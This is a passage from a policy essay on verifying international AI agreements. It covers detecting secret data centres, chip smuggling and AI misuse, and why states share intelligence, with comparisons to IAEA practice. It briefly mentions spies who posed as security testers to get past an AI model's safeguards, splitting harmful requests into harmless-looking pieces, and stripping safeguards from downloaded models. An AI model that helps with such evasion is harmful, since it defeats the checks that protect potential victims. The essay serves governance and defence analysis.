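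Belfield sees a case for including China, because developers outside the agency could undercut its standards, but thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. The obstacles to including China are general hostility, China's objections to American chip export controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. An agency made up only of allies could obtain intelligence more easily but would find it harder to use. For example, the United States might trust the agency with a report on a Chinese data centre, but the agency would have no right to inspect the site.

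Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with a general treaty on aims and principles, then add protocols on particular problems. Their first priority, a protocol on public safety, would leave the least dangerous AI systems to national governments, require licences for the next level, confine more dangerous systems to a joint international laboratory and ban the most dangerous. A scientific commission would assess the risks, an agency would monitor states and companies, a council would decide on enforcement, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Weighing evidence and imposing penalties would therefore be more separate than in the draft by Scher and colleagues, where the United States and China would do both.

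Members would promise to cooperate fully with verification, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave open how to verify and enforce the rules. They assign no task to intelligence services, so the convention would not formally privilege members with good intelligence. Those states would still know more than the agency and could choose when to share what they knew. The council would have no agreed rules on who could see their evidence or how to test it.

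### A coalition built around secret information

Zelikow and colleagues propose a coalition that would assess what hostile governments and "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced AI models, and develop defences. Like Hersman's center, it would combine what companies know about their models with secret information about enemies, such as classified reports, police records or data from government sensors.

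In some cases, the coalition's assessors would build models designed to do terrible harm, under very strict security, to find out what an enemy could make. They could also learn the signs of such a project, which would help intelligence agencies know what to look for. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, information flows mainly from national agencies to the body. In the coalition, the assessors would also help the agencies direct their searches.

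The coalition would not regulate companies. It could pass relevant information to national regulators but would remain separate from them, and it would protect companies' commercial secrets. Hersman's center has similar limits.

Zelikow and colleagues would begin with Britain and the United States and add other members based on what they could contribute. They advise against automatically inviting the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, though they think it offers useful lessons in building trust and keeping shared secrets. Countries outside the core could join a suppliers' group for AI hardware, and China would be welcome to join that group if it set up its own testing institute. Research on safety and emerging standards would circulate more widely still.

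They doubt that a universal body modelled on arms control would work, because companies control the technology, governments have not yet properly assessed the threat, and the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement. They also find the record of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons discouraging. That judgement is too harsh, since its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile by 2023, but their other doubts are reasonable.

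Intelligence services would find this design easiest to work with, because it resembles arrangements they already have. Countries outside the coalition would get general guidance and have to take its accusations on trust.

### Whether the body should have its own intelligence arm

None of the four designs includes an international spy service with its own satellites, intercept stations or human sources. Scher and colleagues left one out of theirs because it would have no precedent on the scale required and because they consider it unnecessary. They argue that superintelligence would threaten every country, so governments already have a strong reason to watch for it.

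Baker and colleagues studied how to check compliance in projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and interviewed 18 experts. They count national intelligence as one of six main ways to do this. The others are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, and staff interviews.

The advantages of national intelligence are that states have used it for verification before and may be able to do so without anyone's agreement. An independent verifier might take longer to set up and would lack the major states' intelligence capabilities, though those states could share some of what they learned. Baker and colleagues also list drawbacks: spying is more adversarial than the other methods, its results are harder for third parties to verify, and it is unclear how well it would work.

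One clear advantage claimed for an independent verifier is that the inspected country may find it easier to believe that the inspectors have not come to steal secrets. The body would lose that advantage if it had an intelligence arm. Few member states would also agree to fund a service that broke their own laws to spy on them.

The strongest objection to relying on national agencies is that it leaves weaker states dependent on stronger ones. Kenya has as much to lose from a dangerous AI project as the United States, but is far less able to detect one. Its officials would see only the tips that a stronger state chose to share, often without the evidence needed to judge them, and would not know what that state had withheld. The argument that governments have strong incentives to watch for dangerous projects doesn't answer this objection, because they may still have little reason to share what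 they find, especially when the evidence concerns an ally or one of their own companies.

The objection is sound, but an intelligence arm would be a poor remedy. Only a few states could provide the satellites, training and experienced officers, so the body would still depend on the same governments, though in a different way.

The body could also reduce this dependence in more modest ways. Besides buying satellite images, it could run its own whistleblower channel and ask members for electricity data, which Scher and colleagues consider easier to share because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. Monitoring devices on chips would give it evidence that no national agency had selected, but Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them. As a compromise, they also suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries to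 conduct interviews. Weaker states would still need others to tell them about a well-hidden site, but they would have more evidence for checking what they are told.

### Criminals and small groups

Apart from the coalition, these designs mainly check whether states and companies respect limits on developing AI. Someone who misuses a finished model may break none of those limits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a group could own up to 16 H100 chips without any monitoring. Training on those chips would take about a week to reach the threshold for requiring approval, and two years to reach the threshold for a ban. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model usually takes far less computing, and a criminal with an ordinary account on a company's model needs no chips. The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 relied on such accounts, so the Information Consolidation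 division would have had no breach to look for.

The draft would help less directly. A halt to more capable models would limit what criminals could obtain in future, and police operations against chip smuggling might stop a group from building a large cluster. But people could keep using existing models, and a treaty signed now would come too late to stop Claude Mythos from being built. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and write that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures.

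Belfield's scheme would act mostly before a model's release. National institutes would test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and could share examples of dangerous answers with one another. Regulators might delay the release. Common security standards would also make it harder for criminals to steal a model. But the agency's tasks do not include finding out who is misusing a model after its release.

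Cass-Beggs and colleagues name deliberate misuse as one of the two dangers their safety protocol should address. They would license both developers and users of AI systems that pose a manageable risk, and they envisage rules against the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. Licensing would give regulators a record of legitimate users and a way to cut off those who broke the rules. But a terrorist would not apply for a licence, and the agency would have no intelligence of its own about people using models without one.

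The coalition proposed by Zelikow and colleagues would deal with misuse most directly, because its assessors could compare what a model makes possible with what terrorists and hackers are trying to do. It would be well placed to help if a group in Britain planned an attack using an American model, but much less so if a gang used a Chinese model to rob people in Nigeria.

Intelligence about criminals should be easier to share widely than intelligence about governments. Even the clause on unfiltered information would do less harm in such cases. An intelligence service could let both the US and Chinese governments see a report about a group planning a biological attack, unless it suspected that officials in either government were protecting the group. A body with no authority over national AI programmes could still receive such reports and warn the countries at risk, but none of the four designs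 gives a worldwide body that job.

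## What intelligence can and cannot detect about AI misuse

An international body could warn others about AI misuse only after someone had detected it. Most published research on detection is about finding secret data centres where a government or company is training a forbidden model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods, five of which don't need the suspected country's permission. Those five are a fair guide to how intelligence agencies might find large projects, but they help much less with misuse, which often doesn't involve a special site.

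### A sense of scale

Power use is a convenient measure of how easy a group of AI chips is to notice. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, draws about 700 watts, so the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone run without monitoring draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts. In early November 2026, the largest known AI data centre, an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic, had an estimated 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

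These figures are not quite comparable because the estimate for New Carlisle covers whole servers. An H100 and its share of the server use about one kilowatt.

Scher and colleagues also worked out how quickly clusters of different sizes could perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which their treaty would ban a training run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined what such clusters would look like from outside.

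| H100 chips | Power drawn by the chips | Time to reach the banned level | What an outside observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Air conditioners like those on many shops and offices |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
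| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | A large building with its own electrical substation |

This is a problem for the draft treaty, because a thousand chips could reach the limit in under two weeks in a building that looks ordinary from above.

### Satellite and infrared images

Satellite photographs show buildings, substations, generators and cooling equipment, and are especially useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. On 21 April 2025 the builder said the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken on 3 April showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The study concludes that satellite pictures are better for following known sites than for finding unknown ones, and it deals mainly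 with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. Their main evidence is a test of a program that looks for data centres in images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better satellites and more analysts than any public researcher. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as somewhat useful even at 1,000 chips.

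Warehouses often cause false alarms because they can look as large and plain as a data centre from above. Analysts can usually identify them by the trucks and loading bays around the edges and the lack of cooling equipment.

Infrared images can show whether a site is running. SynMax, a satellite monitoring company, flew a drone with a heat camera over a 50-megawatt data centre unit. The cooling equipment was in place but cold, so the unit had not yet started up. The drone had to fly close to the building, which a foreign government can forbid. Heat also does not show what the computers are doing, and factories and cryptocurrency mines give off a lot of it too.

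Estimates of even well-studied sites can be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. In late November 2026, it raised its estimate for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Earlier that month, it had cut its estimate of the computing power at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, by almost half after revising its view of which chips were inside, though its estimate of the site's electrical power barely changed. An agency using similar evidence might judge a data centre's size correctly and still be badly wrong about which AI models could be trained there.

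### Electricity use

Most shops and offices use less electricity at night, while a data centre draws heavily around the clock. An analyst with a power company's records could look for that flat pattern. A data centre with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which a power company would notice. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts.

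The pattern is of little use for detecting small clusters. A hundred chips need about 100 kilowatts, and the United States alone has millions of businesses that use roughly that much power, including cold stores and telephone exchanges that run continuously.

A foreign agency would also have to get the records, either with the power company's help or by spying. The method is more promising for sites that inspectors already know about. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a data centre's electricity consumption to estimate how many operations its chips have performed, and comparing the result with what the owner declared. They think this might catch only large violations.

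### Chip sales and customs records

Counting advanced AI chips is easier than finding data centres, because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is very high, because a million chips could fill one of the largest data centres in the world.

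Customs records can show where some of the missing chips went. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as shipment through a third country or differences in how two customs services classify the same goods. A mismatch is therefore only a reason to investigate further.

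Customs officers can also detect AI hardware on a much smaller scale than satellites can. Malaysian officers found $12 million worth of AI chips inside 30 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Much smuggling still goes unnoticed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. At the upper end, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

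Sales records also may not show who controls the buyer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. An analyst who sorted buyers by address would have counted both as American, though Chinese ownership does not prove that either company did anything wrong.

### Financial records

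Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, which investigators could then compare with customs data. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100 chips would cost about $300 million, which any bank would notice, but an order for 16 would look like a routine equipment purchase by a university or start-up.

Banks already report suspicious payments to the authorities. In the early 2010s, one such report in the United States led investigators to an international bribery scheme and they seized more than $100 million. Those payments were themselves criminal, but buying AI chips is usually legal. The AI boom has also made enormous orders routine, so a rule based on size alone would mostly flag honest customers.

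Baker and colleagues treat financial audits and satellite images as supplements to stronger methods, because a determined government could evade either one. But evasion may involve more people and suppliers, which gives other methods a better chance of detecting it.

### Human sources and whistleblowers

People who work in a building can explain its purpose, which photographs cannot show. Large AI projects also employ many people, so a government running one in secret would have to trust hundreds of them to stay silent. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably left out many others, such as those who built and maintained the data centres.

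The chance of a leak depends on how many people know and has little to do with the size of the building. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on clusters as small as 16 chips. That seems optimistic, because two or three people could run such a cluster and might all be committed to the plan. Baker and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may be in a position to report a violation.

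False reports can come from honest employees who mistake a secret but lawful project for misuse, or from people who lie. An Iraqi informant code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American government used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Agencies try to confirm a report with a second, independent source, but the fewer people involved in a project, the less likely agencies are to have one.

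An informant may be the only source who can reveal a criminal or terrorist group's plan before anyone acts on it. The informant may not know or care whether the group is using AI, so the agency may learn of the planned attack without learning that an AI model is involved.

### Interception

Intercepting network traffic reveals little about model training. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data centre, where outsiders cannot intercept it. Traffic in and out of the data centre is modest and irregular. Messages between the people involved may be more revealing, because someone has to order equipment, hire staff and report progress.

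Interception works best against misuse by hackers and propagandists whom an agency already watches. It can also work against a single person if the agency knows whom to monitor. But when a suspect uses an AI service, encryption will normally hide the conversation, and the agency may see only that a connection took place. Breaking into the suspect's computer would reveal more, but would carry greater legal and diplomatic risk.

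Security testers cause many false alarms because a firm hired to probe a bank's defences sends much the same traffic as a real attacker. Conversations can mislead too, since people boast online about attacks they could never carry out.

### Companies' usage logs

The most direct evidence of misuse is usually in the records of the company that runs the model. Depending on the service, its staff may be able to see what a user asked, what the model answered, when, and how the user paid. They can do this for a single account, whose misuse would not show up in satellite images or power records. Anthropic's staff found the Chinese spying campaign of 2025 through activity on its own service.

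Harmless and harmful requests can look alike. A vaccine researcher may ask the same question about a virus as someone who wants to spread it. Security testers also cause false alarms, and attackers can pose as testers, as the spies did with Claude. A respectable explanation in the conversation is therefore weak evidence that a request is harmless.

An AI company sees only what happens on its own service. If someone uses three companies' models for different parts of an attack, each company sees only a fragment, which may look innocent. Under some business contracts, the company also doesn't keep customers' requests. Where logs exist, they may show that a person asked how to grow a bacterium, but not whether that person has a laboratory or has joined an extremist group, which police or an intelligence agency might know.

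It is hard to judge how well companies search their logs, because nobody outside can count the cases they missed.

### Why misuse differs from nuclear and chemical weapons

Nuclear inspectors rely on material being in only one place at a time. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so if that much is missing from a plant's accounts, inspectors have a clear reason to investigate. An AI model is a file that someone can copy without removing the original, so counting the company's files would not reveal that it had been copied.

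Weapons materials also leave traces. Inspectors can wipe a surface in a nuclear plant and find particles of enriched uranium, and nerve agents break down into chemicals that remain in the soil. Japanese police found such chemicals near a compound of the Aum Shinrikyo cult months before its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, but did not act in time. AI-written malware or propaganda, by contrast, rarely contains anything that reliably shows which model produced it.

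Chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material, because they are physical objects made in a few factories. But the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers find better ways to train models, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink much from year to year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this decline to push treaty limits down towards sizes at which detection fails. Chips are also a poor guide to misuse, because running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it.

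The chemical industry is a closer match, since many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. But an inspector at a chemical plant can test a sample for a banned substance, while an inspector at a data centre would have to read customers' private data to learn whether one of them was planning an attack. The operator might not know either. Epoch AI wrote on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

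Agencies also have much less time to detect misuse than to find a new data centre. The Federation of American Scientists study puts the usual time from planning a data centre to opening it at 18 to 30 months, so an agency that misses a site at first may still find it months later. A cyberattack or a burst of propaganda can be over in days. By the time an analyst has asked for satellite pictures, the person responsible may have closed the account, and the pictures would show an ordinary data centre that other people use.

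### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Requests to that copy never reach the developer, so the developer has no logs of them to search. Small models run on a good laptop. The largest need a server with several advanced chips, which users can rent by the hour. The rental company knows who is paying but does not normally look at what the customer is computing. Eight H100 chips draw less than six kilowatts, which is too little to stand out in satellite images or power records.

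These models are less capable than the best closed ones, which users can reach only through a company's service, but they are not far behind. In October 2026 the leading open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Because of that delay, companies' logs can also provide early warning. If a company sees hackers using its newest model in a new way in January, others may be able to do the same by late summer with a downloaded model, whose use nobody will be recording. A warning in January would give software makers and hospitals about half a year to prepare. The delay might be longer or shorter for biology or propaganda.

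Once people are using a downloaded model, investigators have to work backwards from damage such as malicious code on a victim's computer, stolen data for sale or a network of false accounts. National statistics are too general to help with this. Polls by Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents. That is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but a poll of the public could easily miss a few very damaging attacks on companies or governments.

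### Who could give a warning

Intelligence agencies are most likely to give warning of misuse that requires organisation. A state hacking unit has offices, commanders and habits that foreign agencies study for years, and a large propaganda operation has to recruit and pay staff. A terrorist group that wants a biological weapon has to find materials and people with laboratory skills, and in doing so may approach an informant or alarm a supplier. The warning would probably describe the people and their target but include little about the AI system they meant to use. Agencies may also learn that a foreign service plans to steal a model, or that smugglers are supplying a secret data centre.

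If a person with no criminal record and no accomplices asks an AI model for help with an attack, only the company running the model is likely to notice. The same is true of new techniques, such as splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces, because the evidence is in the conversations. But the company may know little about the user beyond an email address and a payment card, either of which may be false.

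What intelligence agencies and AI companies know is most useful when combined. An agency that has an email address from a hacker's server could learn from the company what the hacker was trying to build. A company that finds a worrying conversation could learn from the agency whether the user was a known member of a violent group.

Neither an international AI safety body nor an intelligence agency is likely to see a person who works alone with a downloaded model. That person becomes visible only by contacting someone, buying something or attacking. The first warning of a biological weapon might come from a company that makes DNA to order and screens its orders, while the first warning of a cyberattack might come from the victim.

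## Why states share intelligence with an international body or withhold it

An intelligence service that discovers AI misuse has to decide whether to tell anyone outside its government. If it tells an international body, inspectors or an AI company might stop the harm. But the people responsible may learn how the service found out and change their phones, move their equipment or arrest an informant.

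Governments had to decide whether to share intelligence during the wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, when satellite pictures and intercepted calls could help locate mass graves and show who had given the orders. After Germany released drone photographs, Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. Carnegie and Carson call such a choice a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020).

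A government faces the dilemma only if it would gain from exposing the violation, for example because other states would then punish a rival, and would also lose if others reacted to what it revealed. Carnegie and Carson call this loss an adaptation cost. A government with evidence against its own ally has little reason to share it, so it faces no dilemma. A government also faces no dilemma if its target cannot react, perhaps because the target lacks the money to move a nuclear plant underground.

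Disclosing intelligence can do a state serious harm even when the disclosure succeeds. In October 1962 the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won President Kennedy support and showed that Moscow had broken a promise. Carnegie and Carson found that by the following March the director of the CIA was circulating an assessment that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection.

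### A simple calculation

One can write the choice as an inequality. A service should share when

p × B > q × C

where p is the chance that sharing stops the harm, B is the value of stopping it, q is the chance that sharing exposes the source, and C is the cost of losing the source. Both chances refer to the difference that sharing makes. If the police would have caught the attacker anyway, p is close to zero.

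Suppose that p is 0.3, B is 10 and C is 40. All the figures in this example are invented. The expected gain is 3, so sharing is worthwhile only if q is below 0.075. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, a service could be fairly confident that the body would keep its secret and still be right to withhold it.

The next table keeps B at 10 and C at 40, and compares five things the service could do.

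| Choice | p | q | Expected gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| Tell a body that often leaks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Tell a body that rarely leaks | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Tell the same body, with details removed | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Tell one trusted ally | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.4 | +1.6 |

In this case, a state does better to tell the more secure body than to stay silent, but better still to tell an ally. An international body therefore has to offer something that an ally cannot. In nuclear cases it often can, because many governments have to agree before action is taken. Carnegie and Carson give the example of American officials who would trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

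A single company can often stop the harm from AI misuse by closing an account. A British service that discovers someone misusing an American model would therefore do better to tell Washington or the company than the international body. The body would be more useful if Britain had no close intelligence ties with the company's country, or if the victims were in many countries.

When a state shares intelligence about AI misuse, its source may also become worthless before anyone acts on the tip. A hacker who suspects surveillance can open a new account or switch to a downloaded model the same day, whereas moving a uranium enrichment plant takes years.

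### What sanitising removes

Officials can lower the risk by sanitising a report before they share it. They may leave out an informant's name and job, summarise an intercepted call instead of quoting it, or blur a satellite photograph to hide how sharp the satellite's pictures are.

The same details help a recipient judge whether the report is true. An inspector would want to know whether the informant ever worked in the building, whether the translator understood the call, and when the satellite took the picture. Hibbs (2012) notes in *Intel Inside* that a country might degrade its photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. Sanitising can also make weak evidence look strong. Two governments may send similar reports that come from the same informant, and a recipient who knows nothing about the sources may count them as independent.

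Details can also overcome suspicion that a government is exaggerating the case against a rival. Carnegie and Carson argue that without details, a report may be too vague for investigators to follow up and too easy for sceptical governments to dismiss. The sanitised report in the table therefore has a lower p as well as a lower q.

An intelligence agency could safely report that someone is using a chatbot to plan an attack on a port, but the report would be almost useless without the account name. Including the name might show the attacker that a foreign service had broken into his computer. If the chatbot company then finds the conversation in its logs, investigators can rely on those and leave the original tip out of their case. They cannot do this when the attacker uses a downloaded model, because the company has no logs of the conversation.

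### A body that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson mainly argue that governments share more intelligence when an international organisation has what they call a confidentiality system. The organisation limits who may see a report, stores it securely and punishes staff who disclose it. Its experts compare the report with other evidence, and the organisation publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. This gives governments an alternative to publishing the evidence or keeping quiet.

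In the mid-1990s the United States helped to pay for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but refused to give it intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. The tribunal later introduced protections for intelligence, including holding more closed hearings and using intelligence to find other evidence. American officials then shared information that helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

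Such systems are common. According to Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), Carnegie and Carson collected data on 106 organisations and estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process for protecting sensitive information. They also studied trade disputes and foreign investment, where the secrets mostly belong to companies.

Carnegie and Carson's nuclear evidence comes from the IAEA, which began to accept intelligence from member states about other members in the early 1990s, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq. *Nuclear Proliferation*, the book's chapter on the agency, uses new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examines every known case of a country seeking nuclear weapons. It finds that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear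 facilities.

The theory predicts both changes, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The Cold War ended at about the same time, and Carnegie and Carson themselves think its end made the IAEA's reforms possible. It could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence or give up weapons programmes, regardless of how the agency handled secrecy. The shock of Iraq may have had the same effect. The fall in suspected facilities is especially hard to interpret, because governments that feared detection might have abandoned their projects or hidden them better.

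Researchers can also count only the intelligence that states handed over, so they cannot tell how much states withheld. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that sharing appeared to have become more common, but the clearest example was the investigation of Iran. The United States has supplied the IAEA with more intelligence than any other state has, so the pattern may partly reflect one government's policy towards a few adversaries.

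Evidence from other fields makes the theory more convincing. Carnegie and Carson found that disclosures of commercially sensitive information became more common after the World Trade Organization strengthened its protections. They also studied an investment dispute body that weakened its confidentiality after leaks and a loss of legitimacy. According to the review in Ethics & International Affairs, greater openness there could harm the body's ability to uphold its rules. The end of the Cold War would not explain such an effect.

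The trade results may be more useful for AI, because companies hold much of the evidence of misuse. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to provide figures on its shipbuilders' costs, saying competitors would benefit. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting trade secrets or hiding a violation. An AI company could give the same reason for refusing to hand over its logs, and outsiders would again have trouble telling whether it was true.

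### How secure the body would have to be

States may share intelligence with an international body even if it is not leak-proof. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Member states still used the systems because most countries could not get in.

An intelligence service might be wary of sharing with an AI body because the countries best able to break into the body's computers might well be the ones whose hackers the service wanted to report. If frontier models make break-ins easier, as the Five Eyes cyber agencies expect, more countries and criminal groups will be able to break in.

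A body can also expose a source by acting on intelligence, even if it leaks nothing. If inspectors drive straight to an unmarked warehouse, the host government will guess that somebody told them where to look. If a company suddenly closes one of a hacker's accounts, he may draw the same conclusion. To hide the tip, inspectors can visit several other sites at the same time, and a company can wait until it has its own reason to close the account, but waiting may allow an attack to go ahead.

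Secrecy is of little use if the body cannot act on a report. Suppose an AI body has no inspectors and no agreements with companies, so that p is only 0.05. With B at 10 and C at 40 as before, sharing would be worthwhile only if q were below 0.0125. Carnegie and Carson argue that even an organisation with very limited powers can help by checking claims. Checking claims may help when governments are waiting for a trustworthy judgement before they act, but it would do much less to stop a cyberattack already under way.

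### Accusing rivals and protecting allies

Governments have aims besides stopping the harm, and may choose which tips to share in order to steer an international body against a rival. According to Hibbs, Russian diplomats feared this at the IAEA, whose methods they called "intelligence-driven".

The review in Ethics & International Affairs summarises the book's argument that American intelligence led the IAEA to scrutinise Iran more closely than Pakistan, which the review describes as an American ally. The two countries' different treaty obligations weaken this comparison. Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, while Pakistan never joined, so the IAEA had far more right to ask questions in Iran, whatever the United States told it.

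Governments often have practical reasons to protect an ally. An ally's weakness can endanger their own security, and they may be able to change its behaviour through private pressure. The benefit of reporting the ally (B in the calculation) may then be zero or negative, in which case sharing would not be worthwhile even if the international body kept the information completely secret.

A government may also stay silent about a violation because it fears that other countries will copy it. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson model this motive mathematically with three states: one that breaks a rule, one that might copy it, and an enforcer that knows about the violation. Exposure can make the second state feel threatened, or persuade it that fewer countries obey the rule than it had thought. In the model, the enforcer hides the violation only when it cannot make the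 violator stop and the second state would probably respond by breaking the rule too.

The study compared these predictions with declassified American documents on secret nuclear programmes and found that American leaders had behaved largely as predicted. It concerns public disclosure, so a confidential report to an international body might be less dangerous, at least until the body shared its findings with its members.

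A state's motives for withholding intelligence are hard to separate. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not publish them. It could have been protecting its sources, its relationship with Pakistan, or the wider effort to stop other countries from building the bomb.

Governments would probably have more reason to protect themselves under an AI agreement than under nuclear agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States and China keep nuclear weapons, so the IAEA has mostly investigated other countries. An AI body would have to watch American and Chinese companies closely, since they build most frontier models. The two governments best placed to detect violations would therefore often be protecting their own industries. This is an inference from where the companies are based, since no AI body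 has yet received intelligence from either government.

Fear of imitation could also lead a government to withhold evidence that another country had secretly trained a model above an agreed limit, since rivals might feel they had to catch up. This fear is less relevant to criminals, whom most governments want to stop, but a public warning that hackers have found a new use for a model may still encourage others to try it.

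### Keeping a flaw for one's own use

A government that learns of another state's secret enrichment plant can do little except watch it, expose it or attack it. A software flaw is different, because any agency that knows about it can use it to break into computers. If the agency reports the flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and the agency loses a tool. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for weighing the value of such a tool against the danger of leaving everyone else exposed.

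An agency that shares the flaw loses the value of keeping it secret, V, so sharing is worthwhile only when p × B is greater than q × C + V. In the example of the secure body, the expected gain was 3 and the expected loss was 2. If V were also 2, the agency would keep the flaw to itself.

AI gives agencies many more such choices. In the first month of Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix software flaws, Anthropic and its partners identified more than 10,000 serious ones, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes growing tension between using flaws for offense and using them for defense as both the United States and China develop AI that can find them.

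The same technology may also make secrecy less valuable. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to find previously unknown flaws. An agency that keeps a flaw secret therefore runs a greater risk that a criminal will find it too. If this risk lowered V from 2 to 0.5 in the example, reporting the flaw would be worthwhile.

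But reporting a flaw protects people only if someone fixes it. FDD warns that AI may soon find flaws faster than government agencies can install fixes, leaving them to deal with only the worst. An intelligence agency might then argue that one more report would make little difference. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the United States has set up to help government and industry manage the growing number of flaws discovered by AI. It could speed up fixes, but only for flaws that people report to it.

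An agency may want to keep an AI capability secret for similar reasons. If its officers discover a way around a model's safeguards, they may want to use it themselves, and the company would probably fix the flaw if they reported it. They may also prefer to let a foreign hacker keep using a model so they can read his messages and learn his targets. The intended victims might then receive a warning late or not at all, and the international body would have no way of knowing that the agency could have warned them.

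## How an inspectorate checks intelligence: the nuclear record

An international body that receives a secret report from a government has to decide whether to believe it. The IAEA has faced this problem since 1991. Its staff have exposed one famous forgery, confirmed other tips with their own measurements, and spent ten years assessing a single set of documents about Iran.

### Iraq, 1991

A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts checks on all its nuclear material, but for about twenty years inspectors went mainly to the sites that states had declared. Iraq built secret plants alongside its declared ones, tried several methods of enriching uranium and separated a little plutonium in a laboratory. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* cites an estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon by autumn 1993. The IAEA acknowledged in *The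 Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) that inspectors had not detected the programme.

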